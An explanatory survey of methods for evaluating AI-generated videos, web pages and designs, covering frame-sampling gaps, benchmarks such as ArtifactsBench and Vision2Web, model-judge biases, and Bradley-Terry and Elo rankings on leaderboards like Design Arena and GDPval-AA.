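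Yet when a video model compared the talks directly, it chose the agent's only 17% of the time, and ten human viewers also ranked the authors' talks first. As with the poster quiz, leaving out a detail can lower the score even if it makes the main idea clearer.

### Checking movement against a design

In an animated advertisement, a headline might slide in from the left and a photograph pop up beside it while everything else stays still. *Evaluating Design Video Generation* (Deganutti, Cao et al., 2026) uses 136 layouts whose files specify how each element should move, in which direction and for how long. The researchers gave these specifications to two video models, Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, and used software to track the elements in the resulting videos.

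They also ran the software on reference videos rendered straight from the layout files. These follow the specification exactly, so a perfect measure would give them full marks:

| Check | Reference videos | Sora 2 | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of movement, one element alone | 87.8% | 60.2% | 64.9% |
| Type of movement, full layouts | 69.0% | 61.5% | 65.5% |
| Exact direction, full layouts | 14.4% | 27.9% | 18.0% |
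| Text reproduced exactly, full layouts | 94.0% | 67.1% | 41.6% |

The text scores are the most useful. A language model could read nearly all the text in the reference videos, so most of the errors it found in the models' videos must be real. The direction scores can't be used to rank the models, because both models scored higher than a flawless video. The measure of how long a movement lasts is also unreliable. Its average error was 3 seconds on reference videos with one element, while most of the movements last only 0.56 to 1.12 seconds.

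The comparison on full layouts also overstates the models' performance. For movement and direction, it includes only elements that the software could track in at least 30% of the frames. In the reference videos, 81% of the elements met this threshold, compared with only 56% in Sora's videos and 53% in Veo's, and an element may be hard to track because the model drew it badly.

The text check examines two frames per second and keeps the best reading of each piece of text, so the museum's opening dates would pass even if they were legible in one frame and garbled in all the others. To reflect what viewers need, the check would also have to measure how long the text stays readable.

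### What sampled frames miss

A model judge rarely sees every frame of a video. *Dense Video Understanding with Gated Residual Tokenization* (2025) explains that video models convert frames into tokens, the units a language model processes, and that most keep only a few frames per second. An evaluator who sends a judge still pictures faces the same trade-off, because more pictures cover more of the video but add more tokens to process.

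Suppose a caption covers the narrator's face for half a second at a random point in a film, and the judge sees only frames sampled at regular intervals. The chance that a frame shows the fault is the length of the fault divided by the gap between frames, up to a maximum of 1. With one frame every 5 seconds, that is 0.5 / 5, or 10%, so the judge misses the fault 90% of the time.

| Gap between frames | Frames in a 60-second film | Chance of missing a half-second fault |
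|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 12 | 90% |
| 1 second | 60 | 50% |
| 0.5 seconds | 120 | 0% |
| 1/24 second (every frame) | 1,440 | 0% |

A film with ten such faults at unrelated times could still appear to have none. Checking one frame every 5 seconds has a 90% chance of missing each fault, so the chance of missing all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

A fault can also go unnoticed even when it lasts for the whole video. One VisualArtifactSpec task is to animate standing waves, the patterns in which a plucked string vibrates. The string swings as a whole in the first pattern, in two sections in the second and in three in the third. A marker on each curve represents one point on the string, so it should move up and down with the curve.

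In Kimi K3's version, the three curves completed 4, 8 and 12 cycles in 16 seconds, but each marker completed only 4, so the second and third markers kept separating from their curves. The animation passed all the requirement checks, and Ouyang and colleagues found the mismatch only by following the motion over time. The judge rated the animation −2 for both visual encoding and rhythm.

With a frame every 4 seconds, the curves would complete exactly one, two and three cycles between frames, and the markers exactly one. Every frame would therefore look the same, and markers that began on their curves would appear to stay there.

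More frames don't necessarily fix this. Suppose the curves and markers all start at the top of their swing, which is +1, with −1 as the bottom:

| Seconds after the start | Markers | Second curve | Third curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

One frame per second is enough to reveal the second marker's error, but the third marker appears on its curve in every frame, even though the curve is moving three times as fast as the marker. This is *aliasing*, the same effect that makes wheels in films seem to turn slowly or backwards. A frame half a second after the start would reveal the error, with the marker at 0.71 and the curve at −0.71. To avoid aliasing, an evaluator needs more than two frames per cycle of the fastest movement, which here means a gap of less than 0.67 seconds. Irregular gaps would also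 help, because the frames would no longer line up with the animation's cycle.

### Looking more closely

**Denser sampling** is the simplest remedy, but it takes more compute, and a judge still has to understand what it sees. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on questions about brief events, most lasting under a second. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 26.9% at one frame per second to 38.3% at five, then slipped to 36.6% at sixteen. At eight frames per second, reviewers found that the frames contained enough evidence to answer more than 90% of a sample of questions, but the open models tested answered at most 32% of those correctly. Still frames also leave out sound.

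**Checks on the source timeline or code** can be exact. For the standing waves, a script could compare each marker's speed with its curve's speed and find the fault without rendering anything. But someone has to write these checks for each format, and often for each task, and generated footage has no timeline to check. The timeline may also not match the video. When an AgenticVBench agent reports which stretches it has cut, the scoring software makes the same cuts, compares the result with the agent's video, and gives a score of zero if they don't match. Even an accurate timeline won't show that a joke falls flat because the cut comes too early.

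**Native video and audio input** means giving the whole file to a model that accepts it. This is convenient, and a model that also processes the audio can check whether the narration matches what is on screen. But the model doesn't necessarily process every frame. In *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026), Gemini's video input used about one frame per second, so it could miss the third marker, as a set of stills could. Raising the rate to four frames per second improved its accuracy at counting a ball's bounces from 19.6% to 29.3%, but it still failed on long sequences. An evaluator who relies on the default setting may not know how much of the video the judge received.

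**Human viewing** is the best way to judge pacing, and people are much better than models at catching brief events. They answered 84% of a sample of the Moment-Video questions correctly, while the best model answered 39.6% of the full set. They still miss faults, particularly wrong facts that sound right. The time required depends on how much there is to grade. The Repurpose rubrics contain 1,069 items, so grading three runs of each of 20 combinations takes up to 64,140 judgments, even with one person per item. The museum has a single 30-second film, so its curator could watch it four times in two minutes, including once without sound and once with the fact sheet in hand.

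## Web pages and other work that responds to its user

A web page has to look right, and because it responds to its visitors, it also has to behave correctly when someone clicks, types or turns a phone sideways. A page can succeed at one and fail at the other. The museum's booking page might have a handsome date picker that never opens, or it might save every booking correctly but show the prices in text too small to read.

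Evaluators have three main ways of testing a page:

- **Screenshot comparison** means rendering the page and comparing the picture with a design or a description.
- **Scripted interaction** means running a fixed program that clicks and types, then checks the result.
- **An agent tester** is an AI agent that receives a goal, such as "book two places on a tour", and pursues it in a browser as a visitor would.

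| Method | Faults it finds well | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot comparison | Missing sections, wrong colours, overlapping text | Dead buttons, wrong totals, lost bookings |
| Scripted interaction | Wrong totals, unsaved data and broken links along the scripted route | Ugly or confusing pages; anything off the route |
| Agent tester | Goals that a visitor can't reach; dead or missing controls | Faults off its route; results it misreads |

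### Design2Code: matching a screenshot

Early benchmarks relied on the picture. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Design2Code*, gave models screenshots of 484 real web pages and asked for code that would reproduce them. Their software renders the code, finds the blocks of text in both screenshots and pairs blocks with similar wording. It then measures five things:

- **Blocks**: the share of the total block area that has a partner, so missing and invented blocks both lower the score
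- **Text**: how many characters the paired blocks have in common
- **Position**: how far each block has moved
- **Colour**: how different the text colours look to a person
- **Overall likeness**: how similar the two pictures are to CLIP, an image-recognition model, with the text masked

The position score is 1 minus the larger of the horizontal and vertical shifts, measured as fractions of the page. A heading at the right height that appears 50% of the way across the page instead of 30% scores 0.8.

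GPT-4o, the best model in these tests, scored 93.0 out of 100 for blocks and 85.5 for position. People also compared pages by an older model, GPT-4V, with the originals. They thought 49% could replace the original and 64% were better designed, an improvement that a score for similarity to the original can't reward.

Another problem with the CLIP measure is that it had almost no correlation (0.04) with people's ratings of how faithful a page was in *VISTA*, a benchmark of applications built from designs (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026). The correlation was 0.66 for *VISTA*'s own measure, which checks whether each control is in the right place.

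None of these measures involves clicking on the page, so a menu drawn as a plain rectangle can get full marks. Si and colleagues recognised that dynamic pages would need tests of their interactive functions.

### ArtifactsBench: three screenshots and a checklist

*ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) added some interaction. The benchmark, which came from Tencent and appeared at EMNLP 2026, has 1,825 tasks on nine topics, including games, web applications, simulations and management systems. The team collected material from expert showcases, open collections of web code and case studies, and had models write requests from screenshots. Experts rewrote the requests for clarity. The team then sorted the tasks into 559 easy, 611 medium and 655 hard ones, based on how well more than 30 models did on them.

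Scoring a task takes four steps:

1. Software extracts the code from the model's answer and runs it in a browser window of 1,024 by 768 pixels.
2. It takes three screenshots, before, during and after a scripted interaction.
3. A multimodal judge receives the screenshots, the request, the model's full answer and a checklist for that task.
4. The judge scores each of ten items on a 10-point scale.

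Five of the items concern what a user can see, such as layout, motion and feedback. The other five concern the code, including whether its logic is correct and whether it handles unexpected input. A language model drafts each checklist and people refine it.

To test the judge, experienced front-end engineers scored answers by six models to 280 of the requests without seeing the judge's scores. Six answers make 15 pairs per request, and Gemini 2.5 Pro put the better answer first in 90.95% of pairs, by the engineers' standard. The agreement depended on what the judge received:

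| Evidence given to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agreement with engineers |
|---|---|
| Answer and three screenshots | 90.95% |
| Answer and one screenshot | 87.10% |
| Answer only | 79.06% |
| Screenshots only | 74.94% |

The judge did better with only the code than with only the screenshots. It can tell from the code that a button should open a menu even if no screenshot shows the menu, but it is predicting this behavior without having seen the page do it.

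Zhang and colleagues also compared their ranking of models with WebDev Arena, where, as on Design Arena, people vote for the better of two designs. They report 94.4% consistency, compared with 69.4% for an older benchmark called WebBench. Consistency is based on how far models move between the two rankings. With 12 models, for example, the moves can add up to at most 72 places. If two pairs of neighbours swap, the total is 4, and the consistency is 1 − 4/72, or 94.4%. Two random rankings of 12 models would average about 34%, so 69.4% is less impressive than it sounds. High consistency also doesn't show whether the judge and the voters agree on a particular page.

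The best model in 2025, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 57.0, with 60.0 on static visuals and 54.9 on the tasks with the most interaction. The models are old now, but the method's main weakness remains. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a few screenshots may not capture a long series of steps or the physics of a game. The web tasks in *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* have the same weakness because they are also judged from screenshots.

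### Sixty-four states and eleven looks

Suppose the museum's events page has six filters: free, family, guided tour, evening, step-free and in English. A visitor can turn each one on or off independently, so the page has 2^6 = 64 states. Each screenshot shows one state, so three screenshots cover less than 5% of them. A script that makes ten clicks visits at most eleven states, including the starting state, or 17%.

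A script could visit all 64 states in 63 clicks. But adding two menus with three options each would raise the number of states to 576, and a box for typing a visitor's name would make it practically endless, so evaluators have to choose which states to test.

One approach is to look for clashes between two controls. Number the filters 1 to 6 and test the page with:

- no filters on
- all six on
- filters 1, 2 and 3 on
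- filters 1, 4 and 5 on
- filters 2, 4 and 6 on
- filters 3, 5 and 6 on

These six states include every on/off combination of any two filters. If "evening" and "family" together wrongly empty the list, the test will reveal it. The test could still miss a fault that requires three particular settings.

Whether a page works correctly can also depend on what happened earlier. Kimi K3's reading website lost a new bookmark only after its storage had failed and recovered, so a script that only added a bookmark would have missed the bug.

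The people who write a brief usually know which states would hurt them most. They can name these in advance, with the result they expect:

| State of the museum's booking page | What should happen |
|---|---|
| A visitor chooses Monday 15 March 2027 | The page refuses and offers other days |
| A tour has one place left and a visitor asks for two | The page refuses, and the place stays available |
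| A visitor goes back and changes the date | The number of tickets stays the same, and the old date's places become free |
| The connection fails during the last step | The page doesn't report success unless it saved the booking |
| Two visitors request the last place at the same moment | Only one gets it |
| A visitor books on a phone 390 pixels wide | Every control is visible and usable |

This list covers a tiny fraction of the possible states, but it makes a better test than ten arbitrary clicks. The evaluator can also use it to work out what setup the test needs. For instance, a fault that appears only when two people book at the same time takes two browser sessions to find, so a single agent working through the page alone would never find it.

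### Vision2Web and LongWebBench: agents as testers

He, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision2Web*, use agents to test sites modelled on real ones. Their 193 tasks have three levels of difficulty. A *full-stack* site includes the server and database behind the pages, which is what lets a booking survive after the visitor leaves. The scores below, out of 100, are for Claude Opus 4.5 in the OpenHands harness:

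| Level | Tasks | What the agent receives | Looks | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static page | 100 | Pictures of one page on a desktop, tablet and phone | 53.4 | Not tested |
| Interactive site | 66 | Pictures of several pages and a description of how they connect | 46.5 | 66.7 |
| Full-stack site | 27 | Pictures and a detailed requirements document | 38.4 | 57.6 |

Experts drafted the test procedures, the coding agent Claude Code turned them into detailed steps, and people reviewed the result. Each functional check lists an objective, the actions the tester should take and the conditions for passing. The museum's overbooking test could take this form. The functional score is the share of checks the site passes. A separate model judge compares the pages with the original designs, block by block.

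Prescribing the actions keeps the tester from wandering around the site or finding a way past a broken control. The benchmark also tests separate functions in separate runs, so that a broken search box doesn't make the checkout test fail too. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) also gives each run a new browser session and its own account, so that nothing left over from one test affects the next.

A model's skill at making one page look good was a poor predictor of how well it could build a whole site. Gemini 3 Pro did best on static pages, scoring 55.8, but averaged only 17.2 on full-stack sites. Opus 4.5 passed 66% of the full-stack checks on navigation, but only 43% of those on keeping track of the site's state. In a later test of full-stack function, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 48.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 28.6, though stronger models have since appeared.

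Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LongWebBench*, concentrate on pages more than three screens long. They use 490 pages to test appearance and 129 pages, with 507 tasks, to test function. One agent carries out each task in the browser, and another checks the page's code and appearance to see whether it worked. On the functional tests, Gemini 3 Pro's results were:

- 87.3% of individual steps worked
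- 58.4% of whole tasks worked
- 17.8% of pages passed every task

All three figures describe the same pages. Small failure rates add up because most tasks take at least four steps and each page has about four tasks. If tasks failed independently, only about 12% of pages would pass them all. The actual figure is higher, so the failures must be somewhat concentrated in the worse pages. The page figure is the relevant one for the museum, which can't publish a booking page on which one task in four fails.

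Gemini 3 Pro also powered both testing agents, so it was testing its own output. The results show no obvious bias in its favour, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly higher on tasks (59.4%) and pages (21.8%).

### Recent agents: the right place, the wrong behaviour

Guo and colleagues tested more recent agents on ten web applications and eight Android apps. People marked 8,487 controls on the designs and recorded what each should do. The scoring software finds each control in the finished application, operates it, and scores its location and behaviour from 0 to 1. It multiplies the two scores, so a perfectly placed button that does nothing scores 0, and then averages the products.

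| System, web applications | Location | Behaviour | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 0.732 | 0.664 | 0.553 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.533 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.756 | 0.505 | 0.460 |

Of the 14 systems, 13 scored lower on behaviour than on location. That alone doesn't prove that behaviour is harder, because the two scores give partial credit in different ways. Comparing the systems with each other gives stronger evidence that a system can do well on looks but poorly on behaviour. GPT-6 Astra placed controls better than any other system, but its behaviour score was below the average of 0.543.

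Guo and colleagues also report that 90.1% of the web applications they audited had at least one control that didn't respond. The software's verdicts matched people's in 88% of cases, so some of the failures it reported are probably false alarms. This matters because an application has about 325 marked controls on average, though not all of them count. If the software wrongly failed 1% of working controls, a flawless application with 200 of them would have an 87% chance of showing at least one failure. The average behaviour scores are less sensitive to these errors.

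Agents also have room to improve on other current benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scores 67.20 on the 60 web tasks in VisualArtifactSpec, where an evaluator inspects the results at desktop and phone sizes. Ouyang and colleagues give it more than 71 on each of the other kinds of work. In *SWE-Recreation* (2026), agents rebuild existing applications. The best system, Kimi, earned full credit only 22.9% of the time, and most of its other credit was partial.

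### Is behaviour the objective part?

Judgments of how a web page behaves can be wrong, even though they seem more factual than judgments of how it looks. A booking either exists in the database or it doesn't, but a person or program has to operate the page to find out, and that introduces errors.

A scripted test can reject a good page. If the script looks for a button labelled "Book now", it will fail a page whose button says "Reserve your place". A script written for a calendar can't handle a list of available dates. The brief could require fixed identifiers in the code, which visitors never see, so that the script can find each control whatever its label or position. This works well for a button, but less well when two designers divide the process differently, with one using a single form and the other four short steps.

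An agent tester can handle all these designs, but it makes mistakes. People reviewed 250 of the Vision2Web tester's verdicts and found that 218 (87.2%) were right. Suppose the tester is equally likely to fail a check that should pass and to pass one that should fail. A site that really passes 90% of the checks would then score about 80%, while one that passes 50% would still score 50%, so the 40-point gap would shrink to about 30. The sites would stay in the right order on average, but two good sites would be harder to tell apart.

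An agent that tests web pages may also tend to score them too high. In *EvoWeb* (2026), people and a browser agent judged 300 test runs. Their average scores were nearly the same on tests of single functions, but on integration tests the agent averaged 0.770 and people averaged 0.720. A tester this lenient could let the museum publish a page with a broken step in the middle.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *WebDevJudge*, found that agents checking whether a feature worked often missed working features because they failed to operate them. Models that read the code made the opposite mistake, accepting features that didn't work. When each graded pages one at a time, the agent agreed with experts on which of two pages was better in 60.6% of cases, and the best model without a browser agreed in 63.9%. Clicking through a page doesn't automatically give better evidence than reading its code,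 though these were 2025 systems and newer agents may be better at using a browser.

Sometimes the brief doesn't specify the right behaviour. If a visitor changes the date of a booking, the page could reasonably keep the chosen tour time or ask for it again. Other work can be judged by a standard outside the brief. *InteractScience* tests interactive science demonstrations by simulating a user's actions and checking what appears. A pendulum that keeps the same rhythm when the user lengthens its string is wrong, whatever the designer intended.

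Evaluators can therefore judge a page's behaviour objectively only when the starting state, the action and the expected result are all clear. Two people who watch the same test should then agree on whether the page passed. The museum's list of states makes all three clear for a booking page, but there is no equivalent list for judging whether a poster is dull.

### Accessibility and real users

VisualArtifactSpec includes accessibility among the objectives a page may have to meet. Scripts can check much of it. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, set a minimum contrast ratio of 4.5 for ordinary text, so the museum's pale grey dates, at 1.9, would fail. A script can also check that every image has a text description, that every form field has a label for a screen reader (software that reads a page aloud) and that users can reach every control with a keyboard.

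Passing these checks doesn't make a page easy to use. An image description that reads "image 3" passes but is useless to a blind visitor. Someone using a keyboard may have to press Tab 40 times to reach the date picker. A script can count the presses, but people who rely on a keyboard can better judge whether they would give up.

*FronTalk* uses a web agent to simulate users and measure their experience as well as whether the site works. This can reveal confusing navigation cheaply, before real visitors encounter it. But the agent has no real need to use the site, no distractions and no reason to distrust the page, so its success is weak evidence that the public will be able to use the site.

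The museum could learn more by asking a few people, including a screen reader user and a wheelchair user, to book a tour and then say which entrance they would go to. If the wheelchair user names the south door, the page has failed, even if every button works.

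## Choosing the better of two and ranking systems

Many benchmarks have graders pick the better of two outputs and give no marks, as GDPval's experts did, because choosing is simpler than marking. A curator marking the museum's poster out of 100 first has to decide what a 70 looks like, but given two posters for the same exhibition, she only has to say which one she would rather hang. It also doesn't matter if one grader is generous and another harsh, because both are only putting two outputs in order. Graders can even choose between two good posters that pass all the same requirement checks, and can do so for reasons that nobody wrote into a rubric.

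The drawback of comparing every pair is that it takes many judgments. Five systems make 10 pairs for each brief, and 20 systems make 190. *FigmaEval* (2026), a benchmark of interface design, uses a sorting procedure to reduce this number. If a reviewer has preferred A to B and B to C, the software records A as better than C without showing the reviewer that pair. A standard sorting method can order ten designs with at most 25 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 45. The software stores the inferred results separately from the real votes, which is wise because people's tastes aren't always consistent, and the reviewer might have preferred C to A.

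### AgentSkillOS: 30 tasks and five ways of doing them

*Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* presents AgentSkillOS, software that helps an agent find and combine skills. A *skill* is a folder of instructions, scripts and other files that an agent can load for a particular job, such as making a mathematical animation. More than 280,000 skills were public by late February 2026, too many for a person to look through.

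The benchmark has six tasks in each of five categories: data computation, document creation, motion video, visual design and web interaction. The main results compare five ways of doing them:

- **Quality-First**: AgentSkillOS picks skills and plans the work in steps, with extra steps for preparation and refinement.
- **Efficiency-First**: AgentSkillOS plans the work so that as many steps as possible run at the same time.
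- **Simplicity-First**: AgentSkillOS uses only the steps that the task can't do without.
- **Full pool**: The agent Claude Code gets every skill but no plan.
- **Plain baseline**: Claude Code gets no skills.

The researchers ran the comparison with pools of 200, 1,000 and 200,000 skills. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the better of two outputs for the same task based on correctness, completeness, quality and aesthetics. With five systems and 30 tasks, there were 300 comparisons for each pool.

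The judge can't open a video or click on a web page, so scripts first convert each file to text or images:

| Deliverable | What the judge receives | What the conversion loses |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and slides | Images of the pages | Animations, and how easy the file is to edit |
| Web pages | A screenshot of the full page | Everything that happens after a click |
| Videos | Evenly spaced frames, with the duration, resolution and frame rate | Sound and motion |
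| Images | The image at a standard size | Possibly fine detail |
| Text files | The text, up to a length limit | Anything past the limit |

One task is to make an animation about derivatives and an accompanying handout. The paper praises the Quality-First version for its polished animation, in which a line through two points on a curve becomes a tangent, and criticises the baseline for lacking smooth transitions. Smoothness is hard to see in a handful of stills, so the judge may have preferred the Quality-First video for other reasons.

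A screenshot loses at least as much of a web page. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) instead uses a dataset of 6,858 choices between working websites. It includes a choice only if the user spent one to ten minutes trying out the two sites.

### Showing each pair in both orders

Model judges can have *position bias*, a tendency to favour whichever output comes first (or second) regardless of quality. AgentSkillOS therefore had the judge make each comparison twice, with the outputs swapped the second time. If the judge chose the same system both times, that system won. If it chose different systems, the result was a tie. If one judgment failed with an error, the other counted alone.

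Suppose a judge can't see any difference between two posters but picks the first one 60% of the time. A system whose poster always came first would win 60% of the comparisons, even though its posters were no better. Showing the judge each pair in both orders, and counting a win only if the same poster is picked both times, removes this advantage. If the two judgments are independent, each system wins 24% of the time (60% × 40%), and the other 52% are ties.

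A tie may mean that the outputs were close or that their order swayed the judge, so it is not quite the same as a person calling them "equally good". The published counts contain 178 ties in 900 comparisons across the three pools. The paper describes ties arising only when the judge's choice changes with the order, so this apparently happened in about one comparison in five.

### From wins to a strength

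A tally of wins is enough to compare two systems, but with more systems it also matters whom each one beat. The *Bradley-Terry model* deals with this by giving each system a single number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then:

P(A beats B) = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b)

Software finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. With only two systems, the gap between their strengths is the natural logarithm of the ratio of one system's wins to its losses, with each tie counting as half a win for each system.

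Suppose A wins 18 of 30 tasks, ties 6 and loses 6. Counting each tie as half a win for each side makes the score 21 to 9, so the gap is ln(21/9), or about 0.85. Putting this back into the formula gives A a 70% chance of winning, which is 21 out of 30. A result of 16 to 14 gives a gap of ln(16/14), or about 0.13, and a 53% chance.

The 18 to 6 split is much stronger evidence of a real difference between systems than the 16 to 14 split. If both systems were equally good and every task had a winner, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 14 about 86% of the time. It would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 in 24 decisive comparisons only about 2% of the time.

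A system that wins all 30 tasks would have an infinite lead. AgentSkillOS prevents this with *smoothing*, which usually adds an imaginary win to each side. A result of 30 to 0 then becomes 31 to 1, a gap of 3.43. A result of 21 to 9 becomes 22 to 10, and the gap shrinks slightly, from 0.85 to 0.79.

### What a scale from 0 to 100 hides

The researchers then stretch the strengths so that the best system always gets 100 and the worst always gets 0:

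score = 100 × (strength − lowest strength) ÷ (highest strength − lowest strength)

With two systems, the printed scores are therefore 100 and 0 whether the result was 21 to 9 or 16 to 14. A reader who sees only the scores can't tell a clear win from a near tie.

A system's score also depends on which other systems are included. If three systems have strengths of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, their scores are 100, 50 and 0. Adding a fourth with a strength of −1.5 changes the first three scores to 100, 75 and 50, although their strengths are the same.

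This affects the published AgentSkillOS results. Each system took part in 120 comparisons per pool. The table below gives a point for a win and half a point for a tie:

| Skills in the pool | Quality-First, points | Baseline, points | Quality-First, published score | Baseline, published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90 | 33 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 79.5 | 39 | 100 | 0 |
| 200,000 | 80 | 37 | 100 | 0 |

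Quality-First had a large lead with every pool, 57 points with the smallest and about 40 with the larger ones, but the published scores are the same in all three rows.

### Is the advantage uniform?

The paper also says that the advantage of the three AgentSkillOS versions "holds uniformly across diverse task types". Its own counts don't support that. These are the points for the largest pool, out of 24 in each category:

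| 200,000 skills | Data | Documents | Video | Visual design | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-First | 18.5 | 17.5 | 14.5 | 11 | 18.5 |
| Efficiency-First | 14.5 | 15.5 | 16 | 12.5 | 17 |
| Simplicity-First | 9.5 | 13.5 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 15.5 |
| Full pool | 9 | 6.5 | 13 | 9.5 | 7 |
| Plain baseline | 8.5 | 7 | 7 | 12.5 | 2 |

In visual design, the agent with no skills outscored Quality-First, 12.5 to 11. Other exceptions involve the full-pool agent. With 200 skills, it tied with Quality-First on documents (15 each) and video (14.5 each), and with 1,000 skills it led on video, 15 to 14.

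Each category has only six tasks, so a difference of a point or two could easily be luck and doesn't show that skills make posters worse. The results support a large advantage for AgentSkillOS on web tasks, but its advantage on video and visual design is uncertain. The judge saw only screenshots of the web pages, so the web result covers only how they looked.

The experiment's design also favours AgentSkillOS in some ways. The task writers chose good skills first and then wrote tasks that needed them, and every pool contains the best skill for each task. This is a fair way to test whether an agent can find the right skill, but it probably exaggerates how much skills would help with ordinary work.

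More seriously, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the skills and planned the steps for AgentSkillOS, while the baseline ran entirely on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the improvement may come from using Opus to plan rather than from the planning method. Opus was also the judge. All the systems ran on Claude models, so a general preference for Claude's style wouldn't favour any of them, but a preference for work planned by Opus would favour AgentSkillOS. The paper reports no check of the verdicts against human judgments.

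### Elo ratings

Most public leaderboards print strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

One unit of Bradley-Terry strength equals about 174 Elo points, so the 21-to-9 result above corresponds to a gap of 147 points and the 16-to-14 result to a gap of 23.

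| Rating gap | Chance that the higher-rated system wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. *FigmaEval* points out that the scale's baseline is arbitrary and affects neither the ranking nor the predicted preferences. A rating of 1400 on one leaderboard therefore can't be compared with 1400 on another.

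The original Elo system adjusts ratings after every game, and the organiser chooses how large the adjustments can be. Large adjustments make the ratings fluctuate, while small ones make them slow to reflect new results. University of Michigan researchers found that rankings of AI models depended heavily on such settings, according to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). The Bradley-Terry model has no such settings, so many leaderboards that advertise "Elo" scores actually fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the results at once and use only Elo's scale.

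### Design Arena: the public votes

Design Arena is a website where anyone can request a design and vote on the results. According to Design Arena's *Methodology*, each session works like this:

1. The user types a request, and four randomly chosen models receive it.
2. The user sees two of the designs without the models' names and picks the better one, then does the same with the other two.
3. The two winners meet, and so do the two losers.
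4. A fifth vote settles second and third place.

The site doesn't filter votes, and it weights them all equally. A vote from someone who tests a page for five minutes counts as much as a vote from someone who glances at it and clicks.

The site ranks models separately for different kinds of work. By August 2026, these included websites, full-stack apps, mobile apps, games, slides, logos, images, 3D assets, video and data visualisation, according to *Design Arena*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. It also has separate leaderboards for models, app-building products and coding agents. The museum would do better to look at the rankings for websites and images than at a combined ranking, because the combined order depends partly on how many people asked for games.

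Rozier (2026), in *Web design*, copied the combined ranking for agents on 20 November 2026, when it rested on 369,458 votes:

| Model | Rating | Comparisons won | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1442 | 68.9% | 2,846 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1395 | 67.2% | 2,542 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1363 | 68.8% | 1,804 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1360 | 50.0% | 2,245 |
| Qwen4-Max | 1355 | 62.4% | 3,549 |

Fable 5.2 and Sol have almost the same rating, although Fable won 68.8% of its comparisons and Sol only half. Sol probably faced stronger opponents. If all of a model's opponents had the same rating, winning 68.8% of the time would put it 137 points above them. By this estimate, Fable's opponents were rated around 1226 and Sol's around 1360. A ranking by share of wins would have put Sol well below Qwen4-Max.

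Rankings can exaggerate small differences. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 came second in game development with a rating of 1368, 29 points and six places above its predecessor, according to a Design Arena post reproduced on Backlist's *@Designarena* page. A 29-point gap means voters would prefer GLM-5.2's game to its predecessor's about 54% of the time.

A rating also needs many votes before it settles down. Design Arena leaves models with fewer than 50 comparisons out of its main charts and usually treats ratings as preliminary until about 200. Alibaba's AI Arena, which ranks image generators, waits for 10,000, as *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports. For a model that faces equally strong opponents, the 95% margins of error are roughly:

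| Comparisons | Margin in Elo points |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±125 |
| 200 | ±48 |
| 10,000 | ±7 |

The real margins on Design Arena are probably somewhat wider, because each user casts several votes on the same four designs.

The site's source of revenue is another reason for caution. Sacra estimates that the site had about 5.3 million users in August 2026 and brings in $60 million a year, mostly from the AI companies whose models it ranks. They pay for private evaluations and for data on what people prefer. The site therefore has an interest in keeping these customers happy, although this doesn't show that anyone has altered a ranking, and hiding the models' names protects the individual votes.

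### GDPval-AA: model judges and a moving anchor

Artificial Analysis's GDPval-AA compares agents' work on the 220 public GDPval tasks. The first version used a single model judge, Gemini 3 Pro. In the current version, one of three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) judges each comparison. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the judge sees the two outputs in random order, labeled "Submission A" and "Submission B". Judging each pair in only one order takes half as many judgments as judging it in both. Position bias should still cancel out over many comparisons, but it can decide an individual comparison.

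The software first tests each model with a range of tasks, judges and opponents. It then mostly compares models with similar ratings, because comparing a very strong model with a very weak one has a predictable result and adds little information.

The judges receive documents as both text and images, which is more than the AgentSkillOS judge gets. Comparisons involving sound or video all go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which can process those files directly. That avoids the problem of still frames, but the other two judges can't balance out Gemini's preferences there.

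The ratings come from a variant called *Crowd-BT*, which also accounts for each judge's reliability. Suppose the strengths give A a 70% chance of being better than B, and a judge reports the better one correctly 90% of the time. The probability that the judge chooses A is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Unreliable judges produce closer results, and the model corrects for this so that their errors don't make the systems look more evenly matched than they are.

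Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page gives a margin of error for each rating. Opus 5.5 ranks first at 1866 ± 26, and Fable 5.2 ranks sixth at 1830 ± 27. The difference is 36 points, and if the errors are independent, its margin of error is about 37. The top six are therefore not clearly separated, and someone choosing an agent could reasonably decide among them on price.

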